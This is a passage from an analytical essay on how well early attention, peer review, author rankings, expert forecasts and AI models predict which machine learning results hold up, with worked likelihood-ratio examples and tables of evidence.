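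ARC Prize, the organization that runs the test, published an analysis in August. On puzzles the company had not seen, the model scored 32 percent, lower but still remarkable for its size. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 it scored 2 percent. ARC Prize then removed or replaced parts of the system to see which ones mattered. Replacing the two-speed hierarchy with an ordinary Transformer of similar size made little difference. Much of the performance came from a loop, barely discussed in the original paper, that repeatedly feeds the model's answer back to it to refine. Training on altered copies of the puzzles also mattered.

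The paper had credited the wrong component, as the metric learning papers described earlier had done. An outside team with the code found this out in less than two months. In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, dropped the hierarchy and kept the refinement. Her network, with only 7 million parameters, scored about 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The attention had therefore drawn people to something useful, but anyone who copied the feature in the model's name would have copied the wrong part.

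### Three results from one week in 2017

Most case histories start from a known outcome. The Morning Paper's post of 13 November 2017 is a rare exception, because it named three results that people were then excited about, before anyone knew how they would turn out.

- **Capsule networks**, which later failed to scale.
- **AlphaGo Zero**, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Its announcement in October 2017 was world news. Outsiders confirmed the main claim when a team at Facebook rebuilt the method, released the code, and beat top professional players 20 games to none. Open Go programs still train in broadly the same way.
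- **The information bottleneck theory**, by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby, which held that a neural network first fits its data and then compresses what it has learned, and that the compression explains why it works on new examples. Andrew Saxe and colleagues reported in 2018 that the compression depended on a particular choice of activation function, and that networks without it could do just as well on new examples.

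One of the three clearly held up, one became a dead end, and one is still contested. AlphaGo Zero's central claim was also the easiest to check, because matches against the best players show how strong a program is. A theory of learning or a promise about future image recognition is harder to test, which leaves far more room for enthusiasm.

### What cases cannot show

People remember the cases in this section because of how they ended. Capsule networks disappointed, while the Transformer's poster presented a paper that changed the field. These cases show some ways attention can mislead, such as counting other projects' stars, following a famous name or crediting the wrong component, but they can't show how often this happens.

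Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new papers get a lot of attention and 10 of them succeed, while 19 of the other 950 succeed. Attention is then very informative, because noticed papers succeed 20 percent of the time and the others 2 percent. Yet 40 noticed papers failed, and 19 of the 29 successes got little attention at first. A writer could list many overhyped failures and neglected successes from this field and persuade readers that attention is worthless. Comparing the success rates also requires counting the 931 papers that got little attention and failed, and the table has no cases of this kind.

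Failures are also harder to trace than successes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, list several celebrated papers that other researchers later contested, including two winners of outstanding paper awards at ICML. They point out that a dispute is easy to follow only if someone writes it up. One researcher found that a new optimizer had looked better than a standard one only because the standard one was badly tuned, but he reported this only on Twitter because he believed the field would not value a paper about it. Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as numbers, has nearly 14,000 citations. One of its two authors has said publicly that he could not reproduce the other's results, but readers have to piece that story together from scattered comments.

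Critics have little reason to spend months refuting a paper that few people read. Documented failures therefore come mostly from famous papers, which makes attention look more misleading than it is. A fair estimate would start from a list of papers chosen before anyone checks how they turned out. For example, a researcher could take every paper that The Morning Paper covered in 2017, match each with an uncovered paper from the same month and topic, and ask people who don't know which were covered to judge whether each paper held up and mattered.

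## Do experts, reviewers or AI models predict better than attention counts?

In the social sciences, asking experts who have read a finding is a better way to predict whether it will replicate than counting its citations. In machine learning, nobody seems to have compared expert judgment with early attention on the same papers. Conference reviewers' scores are only weakly related to later citations, though authors have some idea which of their own papers will do best. AI models forecast results poorly unless researchers train them on past outcomes.

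### How often two review committees agree

Reviewers read the paper, which a person who likes a post about it may not have done, but reviewers often disagree. As program chairs of NeurIPS 2014, Cortes and Lawrence sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random, to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or 26 percent, compared with the 37.5 percent expected if each had accepted a quarter of papers at random. One committee accepted 44 papers and the other 43, but only 22 were the same, so a second round of review would have replaced about half of the accepted papers.

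Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. The committees disagreed on 203, or 23 percent, compared with the 35 percent expected by chance, and about half of the accepted papers would again have changed if the review had been rerun. The 23 percent figure treats 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews as agreements. Without them the rate is 27 percent, close to the 2014 figure, although annual submissions had grown more than fivefold.

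The committees agreed least about the highest honors. One chose 29 papers for talks or spotlights (a lesser distinction) and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Six papers got a talk from one committee, and the other committee accepted all six as posters. If ICLR's choices are similarly noisy, a talk there, like the one min-p got, is little better evidence than ordinary acceptance.

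### Review scores and later citations

Two committees could agree and both be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence also looked up the 2014 papers' citation counts seven years later. They correlated the logarithms of the counts with the reviewers' ratings.

| Papers | Rating | Correlation with citations |
|---|---|---|
| 414 accepted | Quality score | 0.05, not significant |
| 414 accepted | Potential for major impact | 0.16 |
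| 414 accepted | Reviewers' confidence in their own review | 0.25 |
| 680 rejected | Quality score | 0.22 |

Reviewers' confidence may have been the best predictor because reviewers feel surer about clearly written papers, which are also easier to build on. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than at telling which good ones will matter. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

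But accepting papers by score would weaken the correlation among the accepted ones even if reviewers judged every paper equally well. Height helps people play basketball, but among professionals it is a poor guide to who plays best, because almost all of them are tall and the short ones are exceptional in some other way. Likewise, accepted papers have similar scores, and a paper accepted despite a low score probably had something else in its favor.

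The narrowing of scores has a standard formula. If the correlation among all submissions is r, the correlation within a selected group is

ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

where u is the spread (standard deviation) of scores in the group divided by the spread among all submissions. Suppose that r is 0.30, scores follow a bell curve, and the conference accepts the top quarter. For the accepted papers u is about 0.49, which gives a correlation of 0.15. For the rejected papers u is about 0.73, which gives 0.22, the value that Cortes and Lawrence found.

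Selection could therefore explain much of the contrast between accepted and rejected papers. Selection alone would not lower the correlation to the measured 0.05, but that estimate has a standard error of 0.05, so the remaining difference could be partly chance. The rejected group is also incomplete, because Cortes and Lawrence could trace only 680 of 1,264 papers. The missing ones probably had few citations.

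These results can't be compared directly with the correlation between GitHub stars and citations, which covers papers of every quality and citations after one year instead of seven. The gain in precision from GitHub data in GitScholar was measured against citations and author records, not review scores. ICLR keeps the reviews of rejected papers public, so researchers could compare review scores with stars for the same submissions there.

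### Authors' rankings of their own papers

Authors know their work better than reviewers do, but they are biased. When the NeurIPS chairs surveyed authors in 2021, the median author gave a paper a 70 percent chance of acceptance, about three times the actual acceptance rate. Asking authors to rank their own papers against each other avoids this problem, because they can't put all of them first.

Just after the ICML 2023 submission deadline, Su, Collina and colleagues asked everyone with several submissions to rank them by quality (*How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, 2025), and 1,342 researchers ranked 2,592 papers. The team then counted citations over the 16 months from the start of the conference. They found usable records for 1,527 papers and compared each author's top-ranked paper with their bottom-ranked one. The table shows average citations, with the same comparison for review scores.

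| How the papers were divided | Accepted papers, top and bottom | Rejected papers, top and bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Author's ranking | 27.4 and 13.8 | 12.4 and 6.4 |
| Final review score | 25.6 and 17.6 | 10.0 and 9.2 |

The doubling in the first row comes mostly from a few very successful papers. The median accepted paper had 8 citations if its author ranked it first and 6 if its author ranked it last. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 were ranked first by at least one author, and 14 had the highest review score among their author's papers.

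Su and colleagues conclude that authors' rankings predict citations better than review scores do. The evidence is fairly strong for rejected papers. For accepted papers, it depends heavily on one paper with 979 citations, which its authors ranked first but reviewers scored lower than their other submissions. The comparison covers 280 authors. If that paper counts once in each row, removing it changes the average citations to about 24.0 and 13.8 for the authors' rankings and 25.6 and 14.2 for the review scores. Review scores would then predict citations about as well as the authors' rankings.

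Each author's papers are compared only with one another, so differences in fame can't explain the gap, though promotion might. Su and colleagues found that authors had posted their top and bottom papers on arXiv at similar times, and that the gap remained when self-citations were excluded. They also argue that publicity at the conference could not have produced citations so quickly. But authors could have promoted their favorites from the day they posted the preprints, months earlier.

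Papers that authors ranked high also had more GitHub stars. Among accepted papers, they averaged 755 stars, against 347 for those ranked low, and among rejected papers the averages were 90 and 33. Stars are an outcome here, so this doesn't show whether authors predict citations better than stars do. Outsiders also can't normally see the rankings, which don't show whether one author's best paper is better than another author's worst. ICML planned to use the rankings in its decisions for the first time in 2026, which could lead authors to rank less honestly, since they might move a borderline paper up to help it get in.

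### Expert forecasts of replication

The largest test of expert judgment comes from SCORE, a program involving 865 researchers and funded by DARPA, the US defense research agency. Tyner and colleagues (2026) report in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that 49 percent of 164 papers replicated by the usual standard, a statistically significant effect with the same pattern. The rate ranged from 29 to 75 percent across the 13 definitions of success they tried.

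Two teams collected human forecasts for a larger set of 3,000 papers. *repliCATS-SCORE* describes how one of them, repliCATS, put people into small groups that followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each person first studies the claim and privately estimates its chance of replicating. The group then compares estimates and discusses the reasons for them. Finally, everyone privately revises their estimate, and a formula combines the results. Making the first estimate in private keeps the first confident speaker from setting everyone's opinion.

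The other team, Replication Markets, let people bet. Each round began with a week of individual surveys, followed by two weeks of trading (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020, *Replication Markets*). A typical contract pays $1 if the study replicates and nothing if it fails. A trader who believes the chance of replication is 80 percent expects to profit by buying at 60 cents, and the purchase pushes the price up. The final price serves as the forecast. In four earlier projects, markets of this kind correctly predicted the outcomes of 73 percent of 104 studies.

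SCORE's markets had a harder task. The program expected to run only about 250 replications, so most bets would never pay out, and traders may neglect claims they think nobody will test. In the first round, 218 people made 1,729 trades on 300 claims, fewer than six per claim.

Both methods still worked fairly well. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, checked them against 37 replications. Across the measures used, the markets had a median accuracy of 73 percent, with a range of 68 to 76, and the groups had a median of 68 percent, with a range of 59 to 78. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives only the best figures, 76 and 78 percent, which make both methods look more accurate than the medians do. With 37 studies, a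 score of 73 percent is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 57 to 85 percent. The New York Times (2026) gives a similar accuracy for 132 replications, which would make the estimate more reliable.

About half of the papers replicated, so guessing would be right about half the time. Citation counts did little better than guessing in the replications that Dougherty and Horne analyzed, and papers with more press coverage may even be less likely to replicate. The experts judged different papers from the ones in those studies, but their advantage is large enough that they probably predict replication better than attention counts in these fields.

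Much of that advantage may come from the numbers in the original paper. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares markets with a simple statistical estimate of the chance that a new study will find a significant effect. It uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success and 0 for failure), so lower is better. On 70 studies, the statistical estimate scored 0.216 and the markets 0.220, partly because traders were too optimistic. Both are only modestly better than always forecasting 50 percent, which scores 0.25. Machine learning papers often report a single run of each method, so they may not contain the numbers such an estimate needs.

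### Automated forecasts of replication

SCORE also paid three teams to build automated forecasters, one of which used software bots trading in an artificial market. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) found that the three systems roughly matched the spread of human forecasts but could not distinguish claims that replicated from claims that failed. The teams had designed them to predict the experts' assessments because few replication results were available.

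Later systems have done better. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that coordinated much of SCORE, ran a public competition in three rounds and gave teams the results of earlier rounds to train on.

| Round | Teams | Claims | Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | Replication rate of the top-rated fifth minus that of the bottom-rated fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 132 | 0 | 4 points |
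| 2 | 15 | 130 | 15 | 45 points |
| 3 | 15 | 41 | 8 | 32 points |

*Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the second. The last round used health behavior studies, which replicated less often than the claims the teams had trained on, and many forecasts were too confident. The table counts only each team's best model, so a user who had to choose a model in advance would probably do worse. The Center for Open Science thinks scores must be consistently below 0.20 before such forecasts could help evaluate research on a large scale.

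### AI models as judges of impact

*SCIIMPACT* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can tell which of two papers had more impact. The benchmark has 215,928 pairs from 19 fields and covers seven kinds of impact, including citations, awards, media attention and GitHub stars. In the citation test, a model reads the titles and abstracts of two papers from the same year. Both have at least 10 citations, and one has at least twice as many as the other. OpenAI's o4-mini picked the right paper 69 percent of the time. Zhu and colleagues raised the accuracy of a model with only 4 billion parameters from 63 to 70 percent by training it on similar pairs.

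By the earlier estimate, the paper with more GitHub stars is also the more cited one about 63 percent of the time. But that estimate covers random pairs, including those with nearly equal counts, which SciImpact leaves out. The models may also have recalled some answers. The papers in the citation test came out between 2001 and 2020, so a model may have read later work that praises them. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this is not purely a test of forecasting, but they think memory can't be the main explanation, because training on other pairs helped so much. Across all seven kinds of impact, o4-mini was less accurate in computer science (64 percent) than in physics (73), medicine (71) or chemistry (69).

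CUSP, a benchmark that *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) introduces, reduces the memory problem by separating events before and after each model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training data ends. It covers 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, 1,141 of them in AI. Six models answered four kinds of question about each advance:

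- **Feasibility.** Will researchers achieve this specific result? Some questions alter the result so that the right answer is no.
- **Mechanism.** Which of several technical approaches led to the advance?
- **Solution.** How would the model solve the problem, in its own words?
- **Date.** When will the result become public?

The models dated AI advances more accurately than those in other fields, with an average date score of 0.48 for AI and between 0.20 and 0.29 for biology, chemistry, physics and medicine. But they identified the approach behind an AI advance only 53 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent in biology and 65 percent in environmental science. Their feasibility judgments were close to chance in every field.

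Even the date forecasts were poor. Every model tended to expect advances later than they came, with median errors ranging from four months to more than two years. One question about the future was when an AI system would score 83 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer. A system did so in May 2026, earlier than any model had predicted. Always answering with the average date of the events would have scored higher than every model, although a forecaster wouldn't know that average in advance.

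People did better than one of the models, GPT-4o, on questions about 100 AI advances when both received the same background material. People answered 73 percent of the feasibility questions correctly, compared with 52.5 percent for GPT-4o. On the mechanism questions, people got 67 percent right and GPT-4o got 40 percent. However, people answered after many of the events had happened, and some may have partly remembered the news, even though the organizers told them to skip anything they recognized. GPT-4o is also far weaker than today's best models.

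CUSP can't show whether models are better than attention counts at judging AI papers. Its AI papers came from weekly lists of top papers and Hugging Face's page of popular papers, so nearly all of them had already attracted attention. The questions test whether a model can foresee the results in those papers, not whether it can pick important papers out of the thousands that few people noticed.

### Predicting which method wins

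Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, come closest to testing how well experts predict machine learning results. They took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked which one scored higher on most of the paper's benchmarks. Each expert forecast was the majority vote of five language-processing researchers, most of whom had published on the topic. These forecasts were right on 22 of 45 pairs (48.9 percent), no better than chance. Using only the best researcher on each topic, chosen after the answers were known, raised accuracy to 60 percent.

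Wen and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and connected it to a paper search tool. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right, or 64.4 percent. On a wider set of 1,585 pairs it reached 77 percent, while models without this training, including OpenAI's o3, were near chance. Chance could explain the seven-pair difference between the trained model and the researchers, but not the result on the wider set. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found a similar benefit from training on public leaderboard results, with small trained models matching or beating leading general-purpose ones.

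These systems predict what a paper will report, which may differ from what other researchers would find. If researchers tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, a model trained on their results will learn to predict that the new method wins, and later papers with the same bias will make its predictions look correct. Wen and colleagues checked that their system was not simply favoring newer, longer or more famous ideas. It was also right 63.6 percent of the time on unpublished projects that other researchers had carried out, but neither check involved repeating a published comparison.

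No one seems to have published a test of how well experts forecast whether machine learning results will reproduce. Liu and colleagues proposed prediction markets for this in 2020, with a separate question for each claim in a paper. They saw forecasts as a cheap complement to reproductions, which take time and which researchers have little incentive to report. AI agents have since made reproductions cheaper. An organizer could now open markets on several hundred new papers, record their stars and upvotes on the same day, and have agents try to reproduce every one, so that all the bets could be settled. The bets would have to be on whether an agent reproduces the result within a set budget, not on whether the paper is right.

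## How should a forecaster of AI progress weigh early attention?

A forecaster should start from how often comparable papers succeed and let early attention move that figure only a little. A careful test by another team should move it much further. In practice this takes five steps:

1. **Name the outcome.** Nobody can ever mark "this optimizer matters" right or wrong. "By June 2027 an outside team will report that it beats a well-tuned AdamW in a model with at least a billion parameters" will turn out to be true or false.
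2. **Find a base rate** for that outcome.
3. **Update by a likelihood ratio**, which is how many times more often the signal appears among successes than among failures. A ratio of 1 means the signal carries no information.
4. **Look for evidence that is harder to fake.** A like takes a second, while a rerun takes computing power and can fail.
5. **Record the forecast and score it later.** Otherwise a forecaster will remember the hits.

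The update in step 3 uses odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The forecaster multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, then converts the result back to a chance by dividing it by one plus itself. For example, a 20 percent chance is odds of 0.25. A likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 1, which is a 50 percent chance.

### Forecasting later influence

Guandalino and colleagues tried to predict which 1,000 of 94,525 papers would have the most citations after one year. A paper picked at random had about a 1.1 percent chance of being among them, or odds of 1,000 to 93,525 (0.0107).

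Suppose, using invented shares, that two weeks after publication 40 percent of those 1,000 papers had at least 100 GitHub stars, compared with 4 percent of the others. The likelihood ratio is 10, which raises the odds to 0.107 and the chance to 9.7 percent. Counting papers gives the same result, since about 4,140 papers have at least 100 stars and 400 of them are in the top 1,000. A paper with that many stars is about nine times as likely as the average paper to reach the top 1,000, but about nine in ten such papers still don't. Choosing only papers with at least 100 stars also misses the 600 top papers with fewer.

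| Likelihood ratio | Chance of reaching the top 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.4 percent |
| 3 | 3.1 percent |
| 10 | 9.7 percent |
| 30 | 24 percent |
| 94 | 50 percent |

The ratio in the first row is real and compares how often papers have a GitHub link. Nearly all top papers have one, versus about 77 percent of AI papers overall.

### Forecasting transfer

In the transfer test by Zhao and colleagues, two of the 19 changes to the Transformer beat the baseline significantly after correction, so the base rate is about 11 percent, or odds of 2 to 17 (0.118).

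- **Heavy early attention, with an assumed ratio of 1.5.** The odds become 0.118 × 1.5 = 0.176, and the chance is 0.176/1.176, or about 15 percent.
- **A gain in an independent reimplementation, with an assumed ratio of 5.** The odds become 0.118 × 5 = 0.588, and the chance is 0.588/1.588, or about 37 percent.

Both ratios are assumptions that nobody seems to have measured. The ratio of 5 would be right if, for example, a second team saw a gain for 75 percent of the methods that transfer and 15 percent of those that don't. The 1.5 for attention could be too high, since psychology findings with more press coverage may be less likely to replicate. If the true ratio for attention is between 0.7 and 2, the chance of transfer is between 8 and 19 percent.

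Applying both ratios to the same method would give odds of 0.88, or a 47 percent chance. That is too high, because attention affects how many teams try the method. Suppose ten teams try a popular method and only those that see a gain write about it. If the method doesn't transfer, the chance of at least one favorable report is still 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or 80 percent. A method that does transfer is almost certain to get one, so the ratio is only about 1.25, and the chance of transfer rises from 11 to 13 percent. One favorable report is much weaker evidence for a famous method than for an obscure one, unless the forecaster also knows how many teams tried and failed.

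The definition of transfer matters more than attention does. The table applies the same assumed ratios to three definitions.

| Definition | Changes that met it | Base rate | With heavy attention | With a reimplementation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant after correction at 1.2 billion parameters, and a gain at 3 billion | 1 of 19 | 5 percent | 8 percent | 22 percent |
| Significant after correction at 1.2 billion | 2 of 19 | 11 percent | 15 percent | 37 percent |
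| More than two standard deviations above the baseline at 1.2 billion | 6 of 19 | 32 percent | 41 percent | 70 percent |

The 19 weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, two successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 33 percent. But Zhao and colleagues put the number of meaningful improvements in the 2021 test at about five out of more than 40 changes, roughly the same rate as two in 19.

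### Estimating the ratios from past cases

To measure the ratio instead of assuming it, a forecaster needs past papers chosen without looking at how they turned out. GitScholar's dated records make this possible when the outcome is later influence. For AI papers from March 2024, for example, the forecaster would find the share with at least 100 stars on day 14 among papers that were highly cited a year later, then divide it by the same share among the rest. The star cutoff should come from a different month's papers, because a cutoff chosen to fit one set of papers usually does worse on the next.

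Measured ratios also go out of date, since authors have more reason to buy stars once others start relying on the counts.

There are too few cases to tell whether early attention predicts transfer. Only two of the 19 results transferred, so the share of successes that had heavy attention can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. If nine of the 17 failures had heavy attention, the likelihood ratio would be 0, 0.94 or 1.9, depending on one or two papers. A forecaster could learn more from the same 19 results by comparing attention with the size of each gain. Until more tests exist, it is safer to keep the ratio for attention close to 1.

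A forecaster can test an assumed ratio by scoring the forecasts based on it. Under the Brier score, a 15 percent forecast receives a penalty of 0.02 if the method fails to transfer and 0.72 if it succeeds. The forecaster can then compare their average penalty with the one from always forecasting the base rate. Weak signals take longer to test, because reliably telling a 15 percent success rate from 11 percent would take about 400 much-noticed methods with known results, whereas about 20 reimplemented methods would be enough to tell 37 percent from 11.

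### Stronger evidence, its cost and its delay

A second group could reimplement a new method at 1.2 billion parameters and compare it with the baseline, using three runs of each, for about $2,300 in computing. Each of Zhao and colleagues' runs at that size took eight AI chips about 16 hours, which comes to about $380 at an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour. A single run at 3 billion parameters would cost about $3,500. The original hardware isn't essential. When Zhao and colleagues retrained their baseline on a different chip, it scored 48.21 percent, against 48.20 before.

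A famous claim can be tested quickly. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) came out 68 days after the paper on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. The main verification run took about nine hours and cost $148.50, not counting staff time for the rest of the analysis. ARC Prize chose to test the model partly because it was popular, with more than 4 million views for posts about it on X. That attention brought a test sooner, though it was a poor guide to the result. Less popular papers may wait much longer for a test.

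**Adoption in developers' technical reports.** Reading a report takes little effort, but the evidence comes late. Barnett gives a date for each of the 36 ideas in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The median gap between that date and the report on the model that used the idea (the earlier report if both did) is about two years and four months. The middle half of the gaps run from about 11 months to almost five years. Some of the true delays were shorter, because earlier models in the same families had already used the idea.

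Adoption is also weak evidence without a controlled comparison. Of the 28 reports in Türkoğlu's sample that claimed a new design or training method, 11 included such a comparison for at least one claim, and four did so for every claim. None of the 26 reports from 2024 onward mentions more than one training run. A forecaster should give more weight to exceptions such as the report on the open model OLMoE, which has a controlled comparison for each of its four claims.

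ARC Prize, an outside evaluator, tests selected models on puzzles it keeps private. Its policy is to publish results within 30 days of a model's release, spend no more than $10,000 on a run, and use a single run instead of an average. The results are strong evidence of what a complete system can do, but they don't show which idea improved it.

The score also depends on the setup. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 percent on a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The run cost $26,000, well above the cap in the policy. When the setup preserved the model's earlier reasoning between requests, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent for $19,000. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after launch. A forecast about a benchmark score should therefore name the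 setup.

Few papers get such a test. ARC Prize mostly tests commercial models from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, and by default it doesn't verify what other researchers submit. Academic evaluations are broader but slower. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) looked at 1,845 publications, most of them journal articles, that compare language models, and found that the median model was 474 days old at publication.

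A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from its assumptions, regardless of who wrote it or how many people liked it. The check is usually quick and takes little compute, and most of the delay comes from writing the formal version. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and that the claim matters. For example, an optimizer may provably converge on simple, bowl-shaped problems but still do badly in a language model. Most machine learning papers make claims about experiments, which a proof can't settle.

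### How forecasters have done on paper counts and benchmarks

Two reviews compare forecasts of AI progress with what happened. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers forecasts that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a forecasting website. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Some were about how many papers in a subfield of machine learning would appear on arXiv by a given date, and others were about the best score on a benchmark.

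Prieto found no bias across all the questions. But forecasters expected too many papers and too little progress on benchmarks. They also expected too much growth in computing power, though some of those questions concerned supercomputers that have little to do with AI. Prieto notes that the number of new preprints over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

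The bias may not be permanent. A Metaculus employee who commented on *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) asked how likely the bias was to be a statistical artifact. The employee also objected to scoring the forecasts as they stood when questions closed, often more than a year before they resolved. Most of the questions resolved before the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, or very soon after.

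Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The organizers recruited them mainly through X and a newsletter, and half of the respondents expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
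| SWE-bench Verified, software fixes | 88 percent | 80.9 percent |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62 percent | 82 percent |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 60 percent | 72.6 percent |
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40 percent | 40.7 percent |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2 percent | 0.6 percent |

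These forecasters were accurate on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. Their forecast of public concern, the closest the survey came to a measure of attention, was three times too high. The survey had no questions about paper counts, so only the Metaculus tournament allows a direct comparison between forecasts of paper counts and forecasts of benchmarks. Both reviews suggest that people expect interest in AI to grow faster than it does, even when they underestimate the technology.

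The FrontierMath forecasts also show how forecasters reacted to a single striking result. When OpenAI announced its o3 model, the best score jumped from 2 percent to about 25 percent. The median forecast was around 30 percent below the eventual outcome before the announcement and around 10 percent above it afterwards, so forecasters were right to update but went slightly too far. The score of about 25 percent came from OpenAI's own test, and Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7 percent.

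### Reading buzz as progress

The likelihood ratio method overstates the evidence if a forecaster counts the same attention several times. Suppose a paper has many likes, upvotes, stars, blog posts and press stories, and the forecaster gives each of these five signals a ratio of 1.5. The combined ratio is 7.6, which raises the chance of transfer from 11 to 47 percent. That is more than the assumed effect of an independent reimplementation, yet one post by an influential account may have started all five. A forecaster should treat them as a single signal unless past data show that each adds information.

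Early attention is also a poor guide to when a result will improve models. Attention peaks within days, while the ideas in Barnett's catalogue typically took a year or more to appear in the report on a leading open model. A forecaster who counts the gain in the week of the announcement will expect progress too early. If a company had been using the idea in secret, current performance already includes the gain, and adding it counts it twice.

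### Ignoring work that drew no attention

A forecaster who follows only popular papers will miss most of the useful ones, because unpopular papers are far more numerous. Suppose that researchers propose 200 changes to the Transformer, that 21 of them transfer, and that 20 of the 200 draw heavy attention. If heavy attention has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for transfer, about 3 of the 20 popular changes transfer, as do about 18 of the other 180. A forecaster who ignored those 180 would miss about six of every seven changes that transfer.

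In this example, a lack of attention is hardly evidence against a paper, since it lowers the chance of transfer only from 10.5 to 10 percent. Finding one change that transfers takes about seven tests of popular changes or ten tests of quiet ones. A forecaster with money for 20 tests could reasonably test some popular changes and use the remaining tests on quiet ones picked at random. The random picks would also provide data for measuring the ratio.

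Small experiments are no reason to skip a paper either. Barnett estimates that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 ideas with no more computing capacity than eight H100 chips. Nine needed almost no computation.

### Signals compared

| Signal | Outcome | Strength | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes on X | Citations after one year | Close to none in data up to 2019 | Days |
| GitHub stars and activity | Citations after one year | Useful for ranking thousands of papers, weak for any one | One to two weeks |
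| No GitHub link | Reaching the most cited 1 percent | Strong evidence against | One year |
| Citations in the first full year | Citations several years later | Fairly strong on average, weak for the very top | One to two years |
| Heavy attention of any kind | Transfer | Unmeasured and probably weak (assumed ratio 1.5) | Days |
| Rerun of the authors' code | Reproduction | Strong for the reported number, weak for whether the method is better | Days, once someone tries |
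| Independent reimplementation with a fair baseline | Transfer | Probably the best available (assumed ratio 5), weaker if many teams tried | About two months for one famous claim, often longer |
| Adoption in a technical report | Capability advance | Weak alone, stronger with a controlled comparison | Often one to five years |
| Outside benchmark run | What a complete system can do | Strong for the system, weak for any one idea in it | Up to about a month after release |
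| Machine-checked proof | Truth of a theorem | Conclusive for the formal statement, silent on practical value | As long as it takes to write the formal version |
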